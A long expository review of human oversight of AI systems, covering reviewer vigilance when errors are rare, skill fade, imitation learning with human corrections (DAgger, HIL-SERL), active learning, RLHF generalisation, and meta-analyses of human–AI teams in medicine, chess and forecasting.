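Some of these measures conflict. Friction slows each decision, so the reviewer's queue grows unless she has fewer decisions to make. Presenting changes together saves her attention but delays her chance to catch an early fault. Mitchell and colleagues concede that users may dislike systems that make them think harder, and that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance that an employer could misuse. Breaks, rotation and planted errors work even when a reviewer is too tired to notice her own fatigue.

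This position paper doesn't test whether the remedies make agents safer. It answers several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent acts, and the user has to follow its plan as it unfolds. This difference is real but doesn't show that people can't learn to follow such plans, and the experienced users who interrupt more often may be an example of people learning.

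*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites three systems, Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, in which agents did better with a person involved than by themselves. In such systems, the person can steer the work as it happens by correcting mistakes or adding what they know about the purpose of the task. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, treat steering as a separate practice from watching an agent in real time and from auditing it afterwards. A permission prompt gives the person much less control than steering does, since they can only allow or refuse one command.

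### Why rarer errors are harder to catch

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searched cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7 percent of the tools when 50 percent of the images contained one, 16 percent when 10 percent did, and 30 percent when 1 percent did. After many images without a tool, people stop searching each one sooner.

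A more accurate AI can still be safer, even if its reviewer misses a larger share of its errors. If an AI makes ten errors in 100 cases and its reviewer misses 16 percent of them, 1.6 errors get through. If it makes one error in 100 cases and she misses 30 percent, only 0.3 get through. But the reviewer contributes less with the more accurate AI. She catches 0.7 errors per 100 cases instead of 8.4, although she reviews just as many cases.

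A very good AI can also make people try less hard. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI systems of different quality to help them judge résumés. According to Collins's *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and didn't improve with practice. Those with the worse AI stayed alert and got better at using it. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people also made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident.

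It is rational for reviewers to cut back on checks that almost never find anything. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, showing that the pay an employer needs to offer to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as the AI gets more reliable.

A simplified example with invented figures shows why. A firm can't see whether a reviewer has really checked an item, so it pays her a fee for each item that turns out to be correct. Checking costs her effort worth $1 and always reveals an error if there is one. Let p be the AI's error rate. Without checking, she still earns the fee with probability 1 − p, so checking raises her expected pay by p × fee. She will check only if

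fee ≥ $1 / p

At an error rate of 10 percent, the fee must be at least $10, and at 1 percent, at least $100. The firm pays it on every item, since every item is correct once she has checked it. Suppose an uncaught error costs the firm $2,000. At 10 percent, checking saves $200 per item for a fee of $10. At 1 percent, it saves $20 for a fee of $100, so the firm does better to let the errors through, even though the effort of checking is worth only $1. The firm should stop paying for checks once the error rate falls below about 2.2 percent, where the saving equals the fee.

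Bastani and Cachon call this the human–AI contracting paradox. A firm may respond by relying on the AI alone, delaying adoption, or even choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. They recommend AI systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that reviewers can concentrate on the weak ones. That works for known weaknesses, but nobody can list the unfamiliar cases in advance.

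The firm in the example could pay for errors caught instead of correct items. At an error rate of 1 percent, a bonus of $100 per catch would average only $1 per item, but the firm would have to confirm that each catch was real. Planted errors, as Mitchell and colleagues propose, make that easy because the firm already knows the answer. They also make errors more common, which should help reviewers stay alert. But somebody has to think of them, so they will mostly resemble errors people have seen before.

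### Losing the skill to step in

The best-known recent evidence that skills fade comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had begun using AI to point out suspicious growths on the screen. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

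Before they had AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. After they had become used to having AI for some examinations, they found one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients examined without it. The difference of 6 percentage points had a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31 percent lower. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

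A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the drop, because anything else that changed at the same time could have caused it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI, so the drop may have happened because the doctors were busier. He also doubted that such experienced doctors would lose their skill in three months. The patients may also have differed between the two periods in ways that age and sex don't capture.

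The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of those 734 patients, which is also a lower rate than before AI was introduced. Randomised trials have generally found that AI raises the detection rate, so a higher workload or a different mix of patients probably explains at least some of the fall.

Even if AI did cause it, the doctors may have kept their skill but come to rely on the marks on the screen, and so looked less carefully when there were none. The remedy would then be different, because a doctor who has stopped concentrating could recover quickly, while one who has lost the ability needs practice. To find out which happened, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then test all of them without it.

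Randomised experiments already exist for people who are still learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026), whose work Bodkin and colleagues summarise, studied developers learning a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average were not significantly faster. Developers need to be able to read and debug code to find an agent's hidden defects. The experienced doctors in Poland had at least learned to find adenomas before they had AI, just as supervisors in Bainbridge's day had once run their plants by hand.

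## Human corrections as training data

When a developer fixes a defect in code written by an AI agent, her fix may also improve programs she never sees if the company behind the agent trains the next version on it. This is the second reading of the claim about generalisation. Testing it requires running the model without human help on cases unlike the ones people corrected.

### How a copied policy drifts

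In imitation learning, a computer records what a person does in each situation and learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that does the same. A person who drives well stays near the middle of the lane, so a recording of her driving contains almost no examples of what to do near the kerb. Sooner or later the policy steers slightly wrong and the car drifts towards the kerb. The policy has few examples to follow there, so its next mistake is likely to be worse. Its own errors have taken it into unfamiliar situations, even though the road hasn't changed.

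Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Let T be the number of steps in the task, and let ε be the policy's error rate in the situations that the expert reached. Compared with the expert, the policy may then make up to

T²ε

extra mistakes. The square appears because the policy has T chances to slip, each with probability ε, and one slip can spoil up to T steps.

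For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 1 percent, the bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100 mistakes. The theory therefore can't rule out that a policy that copies the expert correctly 99 times out of 100 on her own route will get every step wrong when it acts on its own. The actual number may be lower. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence, using each prediction to make the next. With the same figures, their formula gives about 29 mistakes.

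### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects the missing examples by letting the learner go wrong.

1. The expert performs the task, and the computer trains a first policy on the recording.
2. The policy performs the task by itself, and the computer records the situations it gets into.
3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action she would have taken there.
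4. The computer adds these labels to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a number of rounds, and the developer keeps the policy that does best in a separate test.

The bound on extra mistakes is now, apart from a constant,

uTε

Here ε is the error rate in the situations that the policies themselves reached. The new quantity, u, is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a wrong action never adds more than the cost of five mistakes, u is 5, and the bound for 100 steps and a 1 percent error rate is 5 × 100 × 0.01 = 5. If it adds only the cost of the mistake itself, u is 1 and the bound is 1.

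If nobody can recover from a mistake, u can be as large as T, and the bound returns to 100. A robot that drops a glass on the first step gains nothing from an expert's advice about the other 99. The comparison also slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because an error rate of 1 percent is harder to achieve near the kerb than in the middle of the lane.

The researchers tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, with a human expert and a track from which the kart could fall at any point. Plain copying did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were all similar and never showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program, the copied policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the policy never learned what to do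 right next to one. With DAgger, the policy reached those positions during training and learned from the action the expert would have taken there.

The gain was much smaller, from 83.6 to 85.5 percent accuracy, in a handwriting test where the program read each word letter by letter and used its last guess as a clue to the next letter. A wrong guess changed only a small part of the next input, so errors had little chance to compound. Software that reads mammograms has even less to gain, because its reading of one scan doesn't affect the next scan. Compounding is a problem mainly for self-driving cars, robots and agents, which act many times in a row.

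In the racing game, the DAgger policy was trained and tested on the same track, so its success doesn't show that it generalises in the strict sense. It succeeded because DAgger had made the edge of that track familiar, and only a new track could show whether it had learned to recover in general. The Mario levels were new, though the same generator produced them at the same difficulty.

### Who decides when to step in

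DAgger is demanding for the expert, who has to label every situation the policy reaches and name the right steering angle for a kart she isn't steering. In a variant called HG-DAgger, she watches the policy and takes over when it does badly, and the computer learns from what she does while in control. This feels more like ordinary driving, but it puts her on the loop during training. If she steps in late, the data will include examples of escaping trouble but few of avoiding it.

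The system can also determine when to involve a person. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, describes HitL, a method that estimates how uncertain the robot's policy is during training and uses that estimate to determine when to refer to a person. The person doesn't have to watch all the time, but won't be called in when the policy is confidently wrong.

### Robots that learn from takeovers

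Some of the most impressive results come from combining human takeovers with trial and error. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that taught robot arms tasks such as pushing a memory card into a computer's motherboard, assembling a shelf and fitting a belt over two pulleys.

A person first demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times. The robot then practises, and a classifier uses the camera images to detect whether each attempt succeeded. When the robot gets stuck or is about to fail, the person briefly steers it with a special mouse, then lets go. The robot uses these corrections as examples of what to try, rather than simply copying them, and learns from its own successes and failures which actions lead to the goal.

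Most tasks took between one and two and a half hours of training. The finished policies worked without help and succeeded in every trial, usually 100 per task. A run of 100 successes is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 percent. Policies trained by imitation succeeded in 49.7 percent of trials on average. For most tasks, these policies were trained with HG-DAgger, using as many practice runs and about as many takeovers as HIL-SERL. They were also slower, taking 9.6 seconds per attempt compared with 5.4 for HIL-SERL.

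Luo and colleagues also took parts of the system away to see which ones mattered.

| Success rate | Imitation | Trial and error alone | With 200 demonstrations but no corrections | Full HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 29% | 0% | 48% | 100% |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 41% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 46% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

On the first two tasks, the robot needed both the corrections and the practice. Ten times the usual number of demonstrations could not replace a person stepping in when the robot made mistakes, just as extra laps by the expert had not helped the kart. Flipping is too quick for a person to correct usefully, but the robot learned it perfectly from demonstrations and practice alone.

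These results are from familiar tasks. The researchers varied the starting conditions only modestly and did not test the robots in unstructured surroundings, such as a cluttered kitchen. They did disturb the robots, for example by forcing a gripper open or moving the motherboard during an insertion, and the robots tried again and succeeded. But the researchers present these tests as examples, without success rates, and credit the recoveries more to the robots' own exploration than to the person.

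Later work has focused on getting more out of each correction. *Semantics-to-Contact* lists methods that learn recovery behaviour from human corrections in long tasks, or use takeovers to steer large pretrained robot models away from bad movements. It criticises these methods for not explicitly dealing with changes in what the robot sees. *ReF-HIL* (2026) compares its own method with HG-DAgger and HIL-SERL on five real tasks, starting each from 20 demonstrations and adding human corrections during practice. It measures how often the robot succeeds by itself, how much help it needs and how fast it works. All three matter in a factory, but a robot can do well on them without being able to handle an object it has never seen.

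### Choosing which unfamiliar cases to label

A person teaching a robot can see from its mistakes where to step in. A hospital with 100,000 unlabelled scans from a new machine has no such guide for choosing which to label, and its radiologists can get through perhaps a few hundred. Active learning methods pick the cases from which a model would learn most.

The obvious choice is to ask people about the cases where the model has low confidence. Miao and Liu (2022) describe a trial of this in *Rethinking human-in-the-loop for artificial augmented intelligence*, using wildlife cameras in a national park in Mozambique, where new species appeared in later pictures. People labelled only the low-confidence images. The next version of the model was trained on those labels and on the model's own predictions for the other 72.2 percent.

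The existing labels matched 90.2 percent of the answers the model kept. The model had low confidence on 82.6 percent of the images of new species, so these went to people. It gave the remaining 17.4 percent the name of a familiar species, and those images went into the training data with the wrong name. Training a model on its own confident answers can therefore reinforce mistakes that no person has checked.

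Confidence also fails to separate unfamiliar cases the AI should learn to handle from those it should reject. Suppose the hospital's new scans arrive mixed with some misfiled ultrasound pictures. The AI should learn to read the new scans and to reject the ultrasound pictures. If radiologists label whichever images the AI is least confident about, they may spend most of their time marking ultrasound pictures as "not a mammogram".

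Bai, Zhang and Nowak, in *AHA* (2024), propose a better place to look. Their method sorts the images by how unfamiliar they seem to a detector and searches for the point where images of known and unknown kinds are about equally common. The detector is least reliable there, so each label tells it most. To find that point, the method looks for the cut-off below which known images outnumber unknown ones by the widest margin. Suppose ten images, from least to most unfamiliar, are

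known, known, known, unknown, known, known, unknown, unknown, known, unknown

The surplus of known images peaks at four after the sixth image, so the cut-off goes there. In practice nobody knows these labels in advance, so people first label a few images to narrow the search, and the remaining labels are used for images just above and below the cut-off.

One comparison tested three selection rules, each limited to 500 labels. The known images were small photographs in ten categories, some altered, for example by blurring or noise. The unknown images were pictures of textures.

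| Images chosen for labelling | Familiar | Altered | Unknown kind | Accuracy on altered images | Unknown images accepted as known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most unfamiliar | 0 | 87 | 413 | 85.4% | 8.5% |
| Those near the detector's usual threshold | 67 | 263 | 170 | 87.6% | 9.5% |
| AHA's choice | 17 | 219 | 264 | 88.8% | 4.7% |

With the same number of labels, choosing images well gave about three points more accuracy than labelling the strangest ones. The second rule found more altered images but did slightly worse, so the gain did not come only from finding more of them.

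In the main results, averaged over five sources of unknown images, AHA used a few hundred human labels to classify 90.0 percent of the altered images correctly, and it accepted 3.5 percent of the unknown ones. The best earlier method, which used the same mixed data without human labels, classified 85.0 percent of the altered images correctly and accepted 19.3 percent of the unknown ones. AHA's accuracy on familiar images stayed at about 94 percent. *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback* (Bai, Du and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach, in which people label a small selection of the data a model receives in use. It also reports large gains over earlier methods and proves bounds on the model's error.

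For a hospital, AHA is probably the most encouraging result here, since labelling 500 scans takes a few days. But AHA was tested on images altered in the same ways as those people had labelled, so the benefit may not carry over to a new scanner. In experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, training on one distortion hardly helped with others. AHA also treats every human label as correct.

### Training language models on human preferences

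Companies train language models on two kinds of human input. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and say which is better. Their choices train a reward model, which predicts what people would prefer, and the language model then practises writing answers that get a high score. Developers usually maximise

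r(x, y) − βD

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to request x, and D measures how far the language model has moved from its fine-tuned version. The weight β stops it from moving too far in pursuit of a high score.

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods on unfamiliar inputs, using a small model from Meta. They trained some versions to summarise Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. They trained others to follow instructions and tested them on a varied collection of requests from elsewhere and a harder set of multi-step requests. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was better than a reference answer.

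RLHF did better than supervised fine-tuning on every test set, familiar or not. But the two methods lost about the same amount of quality on news articles and the varied requests, and RLHF lost much less only on the multi-step requests.

Supervised fine-tuning may have done worse because it has the same problem as the kart. The model learns to continue text that somebody else wrote, but in use it has to continue its own, mistakes included. RLHF trains it on answers it wrote itself. Kirk and colleagues did not test why RLHF did better. Their RLHF models started from the fine-tuned ones and were then also trained on human comparisons (about 64,000 for the summaries), so the advantage might come from more human input of any kind.

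The reward model matched people's choices between summaries 75.8 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 71.6 percent on news articles, where people also agreed less with one another. When the researchers had the fine-tuned model write 16 summaries and used the reward model to pick the best, quality dropped on news articles by the same amount as it did without this selection. The drop seems to have come from the fine-tuned model's writing, while the reward model's ability to judge summaries carried over almost intact.

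Kirk and colleagues collected 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and found that RLHF made the summaries more alike. Summaries of the same post differed much less in wording and meaning than with supervised fine-tuning, and summaries of different posts also became somewhat more similar. Raising β reduced both quality and variety, even though it keeps the model closer to its fine-tuned version.

Repetitive output is a drawback for writing stories. It may also weaken one of the scores used to decide when to refer a case to a person, which measures how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. If training makes a model repeat itself whether or not it is right, ten matching answers are weaker evidence that the answer is correct.

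These models are tiny by 2026 standards, so the results may not hold for current ones. Later research has examined both findings more closely. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measures diversity after each stage of training and finds that the supervised and reward-based stages have different effects on the variety of the model's word-by-word predictions and of its finished answers.

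Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, observe that RLHF models get worse when the task differs a lot from the one people gave their preferences on. They therefore train models to do well on whichever mix of requests they handle worst, within a chosen range of possible mixes. This protects against changes within that range, but developers have to choose the range before they know what will change.

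Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove a bound on the error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the amount of training data, so four times as much human feedback halves the bound. The proof uses a simplified reward model and requires the training data to cover the relevant features well enough. That condition is most likely to fail for new kinds of requests.

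### When the corrections are wrong

A model that learns from corrections also learns the mistakes in them. This can cancel the benefit, as in the invented example where radiologists corrected 24 of the AI's 100 errors on the new scanner and wrongly overturned 27 of its 900 correct readings. If the supplier trains the next version on the readings the radiologists signed, 103 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, compared with 100 if the AI had labelled the scans alone. Of these 103, 76 are the AI's own errors, which the radiologists approved and the supplier now uses as training labels.

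A model can average out random errors in human corrections over many examples. Errors that follow a pattern do more harm, and people who have seen the AI's advice tend to repeat its errors. The supplier of an AI that reads scans would get better labels from radiologists who read the scans without it, and better ones still from biopsies where they exist.

In the wildlife trial, some of the mistakes were in the original labels, which students and volunteers had supplied. When experts reviewed the model's confident answers that disagreed with those labels, they found that many of the answers were right. Training the model to match the labels would have made it worse on those images.

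A model is less vulnerable to poor human corrections if it can check them against results. According to Luo and colleagues, the advantage of HIL-SERL over imitation tends to grow as the corrections get worse. If a person inserts the memory card clumsily, the robot can find a better way, because the classifier detects whether the card went in. People can still mislead the robot, and Luo and colleagues advise against long takeovers that carry it all the way to success, because early in training these make it overestimate its chances. A screening program can't check as quickly whether it was right to clear a woman.

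### Training people out of the loop

At the start of HIL-SERL's training, a person often steps in to correct the robot. As the robot improves, these corrections become rarer and shorter until they stop. The robot then works faster than the robots that learned by imitating people.

This is good evidence for involving people in training, but it gives a factory no reason to keep them beside the robot afterwards. Likewise, if 500 well-chosen labels made the hospital's AI as good on the new scanner as on the old one, the hospital would no longer need radiologists to correct the AI's work on the new scanner.

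People would still be needed to correct the system when conditions changed. Miao and Liu describe wildlife recognition as an endless loop, since animals migrate, invade and return, and someone has to name each new species. They suggest judging such a system by how much human work it saves over many rounds. By that measure, people contribute occasionally, mostly just after a change.

However, those few labels have to be good and come from people who can read unfamiliar scans without the AI. A hospital could have its radiologists read a small share of scans unaided throughout the year, which would keep them in practice and produce labels that the AI had not influenced.

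## Human–AI teams compared with AI alone

If training on human corrections can make a model good enough to work alone, a hospital needs another reason to keep a radiologist in the loop. Accuracy would be a reason only if the radiologist and the software together are more accurate than the software alone. Researchers have compared human–AI teams with AI alone in well over a hundred experiments, nearly all on familiar cases.

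### The 2024 meta-analysis

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each paper had to report an original experiment in which a person and an AI system worked on a task together, with scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the team. It also had to give the design, the number of participants and the spread of their scores, or enough information to work these out. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons.

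Requiring an AI-alone score excludes many studies that seem to favour teams. As *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out, many teams have beaten unaided people mainly because the AI was already more accurate than the people. People could have got the same improvement by accepting every answer the AI gave.

The meta-analysis expresses each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a slight correction for small samples. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

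| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

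On average, AI helped people, but the team did worse than the better of the two alone. In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of answers, while in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Teams did significantly better on creation tasks than on decision tasks, but only 34 comparisons involved creation tasks, too few to show that teams outperformed both the person and the AI working alone.

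Results differed most according to whether the people or the AI performed better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time and the team 69 percent, which was worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time and the team 90 percent, which was better than either alone. This may be because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer.

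Comparing a team with the higher scorer of the person and the AI may make teams look slightly worse than they are. If the person and the AI each have a true accuracy of 70 percent, and chance moves each measured score by about two points, the higher score will average about 71 percent. A team that was also 70 percent accurate would then appear about one point worse. This effect matters most when the person and the AI are about equally good, and it is too small to explain a g of −0.54.

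In more than 95 percent of the systems studied, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, so the results provide very little evidence about referral. Only three experiments assigned different parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, and their average effect (g = 0.22) had a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

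The meta-analysis recorded 11 features of each experiment, but not whether the cases resembled the AI's training data. Experimenters usually split one dataset at random into training and test cases, which makes the test cases familiar to the AI. The average of −0.23 therefore mostly describes familiar cases, and a supporter of human oversight could reasonably object that it leaves out the situations where people are supposed to help.

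### Newer experiments with generative AI

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the figures. The agents accepted 420 peer-reviewed papers with 1,955 comparisons between teams and people alone. Teams again did better than people alone, with an average g of 0.53.

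Only 54 experiments also tested the AI alone. In those, teams did worse than the human alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, with a g of −0.35 (95 percent confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Without eight outlying experiments, g was −0.20. The new estimate is not clearly worse than the 2024 one, since the intervals overlap and the experiments are almost entirely different.

Teams came closer to outperforming both the person alone and the AI alone when the two handled different parts of the task. This fits the 2024 suggestion that designers should divide the work, but the analysis was exploratory, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways. Crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did.

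The automated method is another reason for caution. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. A second AI agent, using a different company's model, agreed with 90 percent of the decisions about abstracts and 83 percent of those about full papers. It also checked the data extracted from 30 papers and found no wrong figures, but two AI systems can make the same mistake.

Reviews of health care report similar results. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which AI generally helped clinicians, but teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 studies, found that most of the studies reported benefits for teams, usually in short-term task performance rather than patients' health.

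### A direct test on unfamiliar cases

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, suspected that randomly chosen test cases gave the AI an unfair advantage. They expected people to be better at spotting its mistakes on cases unlike its training data, so they tested teams on cases both similar to and different from that data.

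The study used three tasks. In the first, participants predicted whether a defendant released before trial would be arrested again or miss a court date. In the second, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In both tasks, participants saw seven facts about the defendant, such as age, race and criminal record. In the third, participants read a short online biography and chose the person's profession from five: physician, surgeon, professor, teacher or psychologist.

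The researchers made some cases unfamiliar to the AI by leaving them out of its training data. In the first task, the AI learned only from defendants aged 25 or over, so younger defendants were unfamiliar. In the second, the age cutoff was 26. In the third, the AI learned only from biographies of at least 281 characters, so shorter ones were unfamiliar. The researchers chose the cutoffs that made the AI's accuracy drop the most.

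Each task had 1,296 participants, recruited through Amazon's crowdwork service. Each participant judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. The researchers randomly assigned participants to six groups of 216. One group never saw the AI's predictions. Two saw them only while practising on five or six examples. The other three also saw them, with explanations, while judging the test cases. Some explanations highlighted the facts or words that influenced the AI, while interactive ones let participants change a defendant's details or delete words and watch the prediction change.

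The table shows how often people and the AI were right when each worked alone.

| Task | Familiar: people | Familiar: AI | Unfamiliar: people | Unfamiliar: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the terms of release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending within two years | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession from a biography | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On familiar cases, every group did significantly worse than the AI in all three tasks. On unfamiliar cases, every group still did significantly worse in the biography task. In the two defendant tasks, some groups scored slightly higher than the AI, but not significantly. One was the group that never saw the AI's predictions, so its small lead can't be due to teamwork.

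The gap between participants and the AI narrowed in almost every group, as the researchers had predicted. But in the defendant tasks, it narrowed because the AI's accuracy fell by 13.4 and 9.4 points while people's fell by 5.0 and 5.5. As with the invented hospital figures, the smaller fall didn't give people a useful lead. On unfamiliar defendants, both people and the AI were only a few points more accurate than a coin toss.

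One result seems more encouraging. In the first task, participants were less likely to agree with the AI's wrong predictions when the defendant was unfamiliar. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may be better at contributing what the AI lacks in such cases. However, the judgements of participants who never saw a prediction also matched the AI's errors less often in these cases, and those participants can't have been rejecting bad advice. The difference gives a team an opportunity to correct the AI's errors, but it doesn't show that people who see the AI's advice can take that opportunity.

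Advice helped only in the biography task, where participants who saw predictions during the test were more accurate than those who didn't, though less accurate than the AI. In the defendant tasks, no group did significantly better than another. Interactive explanations didn't improve accuracy in any task, although participants in the defendant tasks found them more useful than simple explanations.

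### How far the result reaches

Judges might predict defendants' behaviour better than crowdworkers do, and an expert might know why a rule that holds for older defendants fails for a 19-year-old. The participants also saw only the seven facts that the AI used, whereas a judge might know that a defendant had just found a job or lost his home. The experiment therefore left out the kind of information that gives people their most reliable advantage over AI.

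The AI was a linear model, which adds up a weight for each fact or word. A modern language model might lose less accuracy on short biographies, or none, because it was trained on so many texts of every length. This would make it harder for a team to beat, and people might also find the model's mistakes harder to recognise.

The shift was also mild, because a 22-year-old defendant's record has the same seven entries as a 40-year-old's, and the entries mean the same things. The experiment doesn't show how teams cope with larger changes, such as a new scanner or a new guideline.

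The study could also easily have missed a real gain of one percentage point over the AI, because each group made about 2,160 judgements on unfamiliar cases per task, which gives a margin of error of at least two points on its accuracy. It is unlikely to have missed a gain of ten points, and the researchers had chosen the unfamiliar cases to put the AI at a disadvantage.

### Chess after Deep Blue

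Chess has the longest record of human–AI teams, so it shows how a person's contribution changes as the machine improves. In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A year later, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both could consult a computer. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. Kasparov later wrote in the *New York Review of Books* that the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

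The León match set one mixed team against another, so it couldn't show whether either would have beaten a computer playing alone. Online "freestyle" tournaments, which began in 2005, allowed that comparison because people, computers and mixed teams could all enter. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won the first one, finishing ahead of both Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, and grandmasters using computers. The same summer, Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the world's best players, by 5½ points to ½.

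Mixed teams beat the best computers when those computers could already beat the best human players. This is an exception to the pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis, where teams usually did worse than the AI alone if the AI was stronger than the human. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill in directing their computers to look deeply into the right positions. But the amateurs also had three computers, so some of their success may have come from comparing the machines' analyses rather than from human judgement.

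In freestyle chess, the advantage of human–computer teams over computers alone didn't last. Kevin Kelly reported in *Wired* that mixed teams won 53 games in a 2014 freestyle event and computers alone won 42, though these totals don't show which did better per game. In a large freestyle tournament in 2017, a computer playing alone finished ahead of every mixed team.

Ratings give an idea of why. Under the Elo system, a player rated d points below an opponent can expect to score

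1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating, the highest any person has reached, is 2882, and the best programs stand at about 3600 on lists for computers. The two lists aren't strictly comparable, but a gap of 718 points would give Carlsen about 0.016 points per game, or one draw in about 30 games. When he disagreed with the program about a move, he would need a very good reason to overrule it.

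In correspondence chess, players may use computers and have days to think about each move. Most top-level games now end in draws, so anything people still contribute rarely changes the result.

Chess positions count as mostly familiar here, even though most games reach one that nobody has seen before, because the rules and the aim stay the same and a program can practise on any number of games. However, superhuman Go programs have blind spots despite similar practice.

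### Forecasting

Forecasters estimate the chance of future events, such as an election result or a ceasefire. A common measure of their accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

A team can improve its forecasts by averaging, without knowing who is right about which question. Let P be the people's Brier score, A the AI's, and D the average squared difference between their forecasts. If the people's forecast has weight w and the AI's has 1 − w, the combined score is

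wP + (1 − w)A − w(1 − w)D

The last term is the team's gain from disagreement. When the AI is better, giving people a little weight helps only if D is larger than P − A. Suppose people score 0.12, the AI scores 0.10, and their forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points, so D is 0.04. The best weight for people is then a quarter, which lowers the team's score to 0.0975. If the AI improves to 0.07 and nothing else changes, P − A rises to 0.05, above D, and giving people any weight makes the forecasts worse.

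The American intelligence research agency IARPA ran a large contest for systems that combine human and machine forecasts, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. In one system, SAGE, 1,085 people forecast 398 problems over eight months, some with access to statistical models' forecasts. Combining human and machine forecasts gave more accurate results than a baseline without machine forecasts. This shows that machine forecasts can help people. It is harder to show that people improve on machine forecasts alone, which this comparison did not test.

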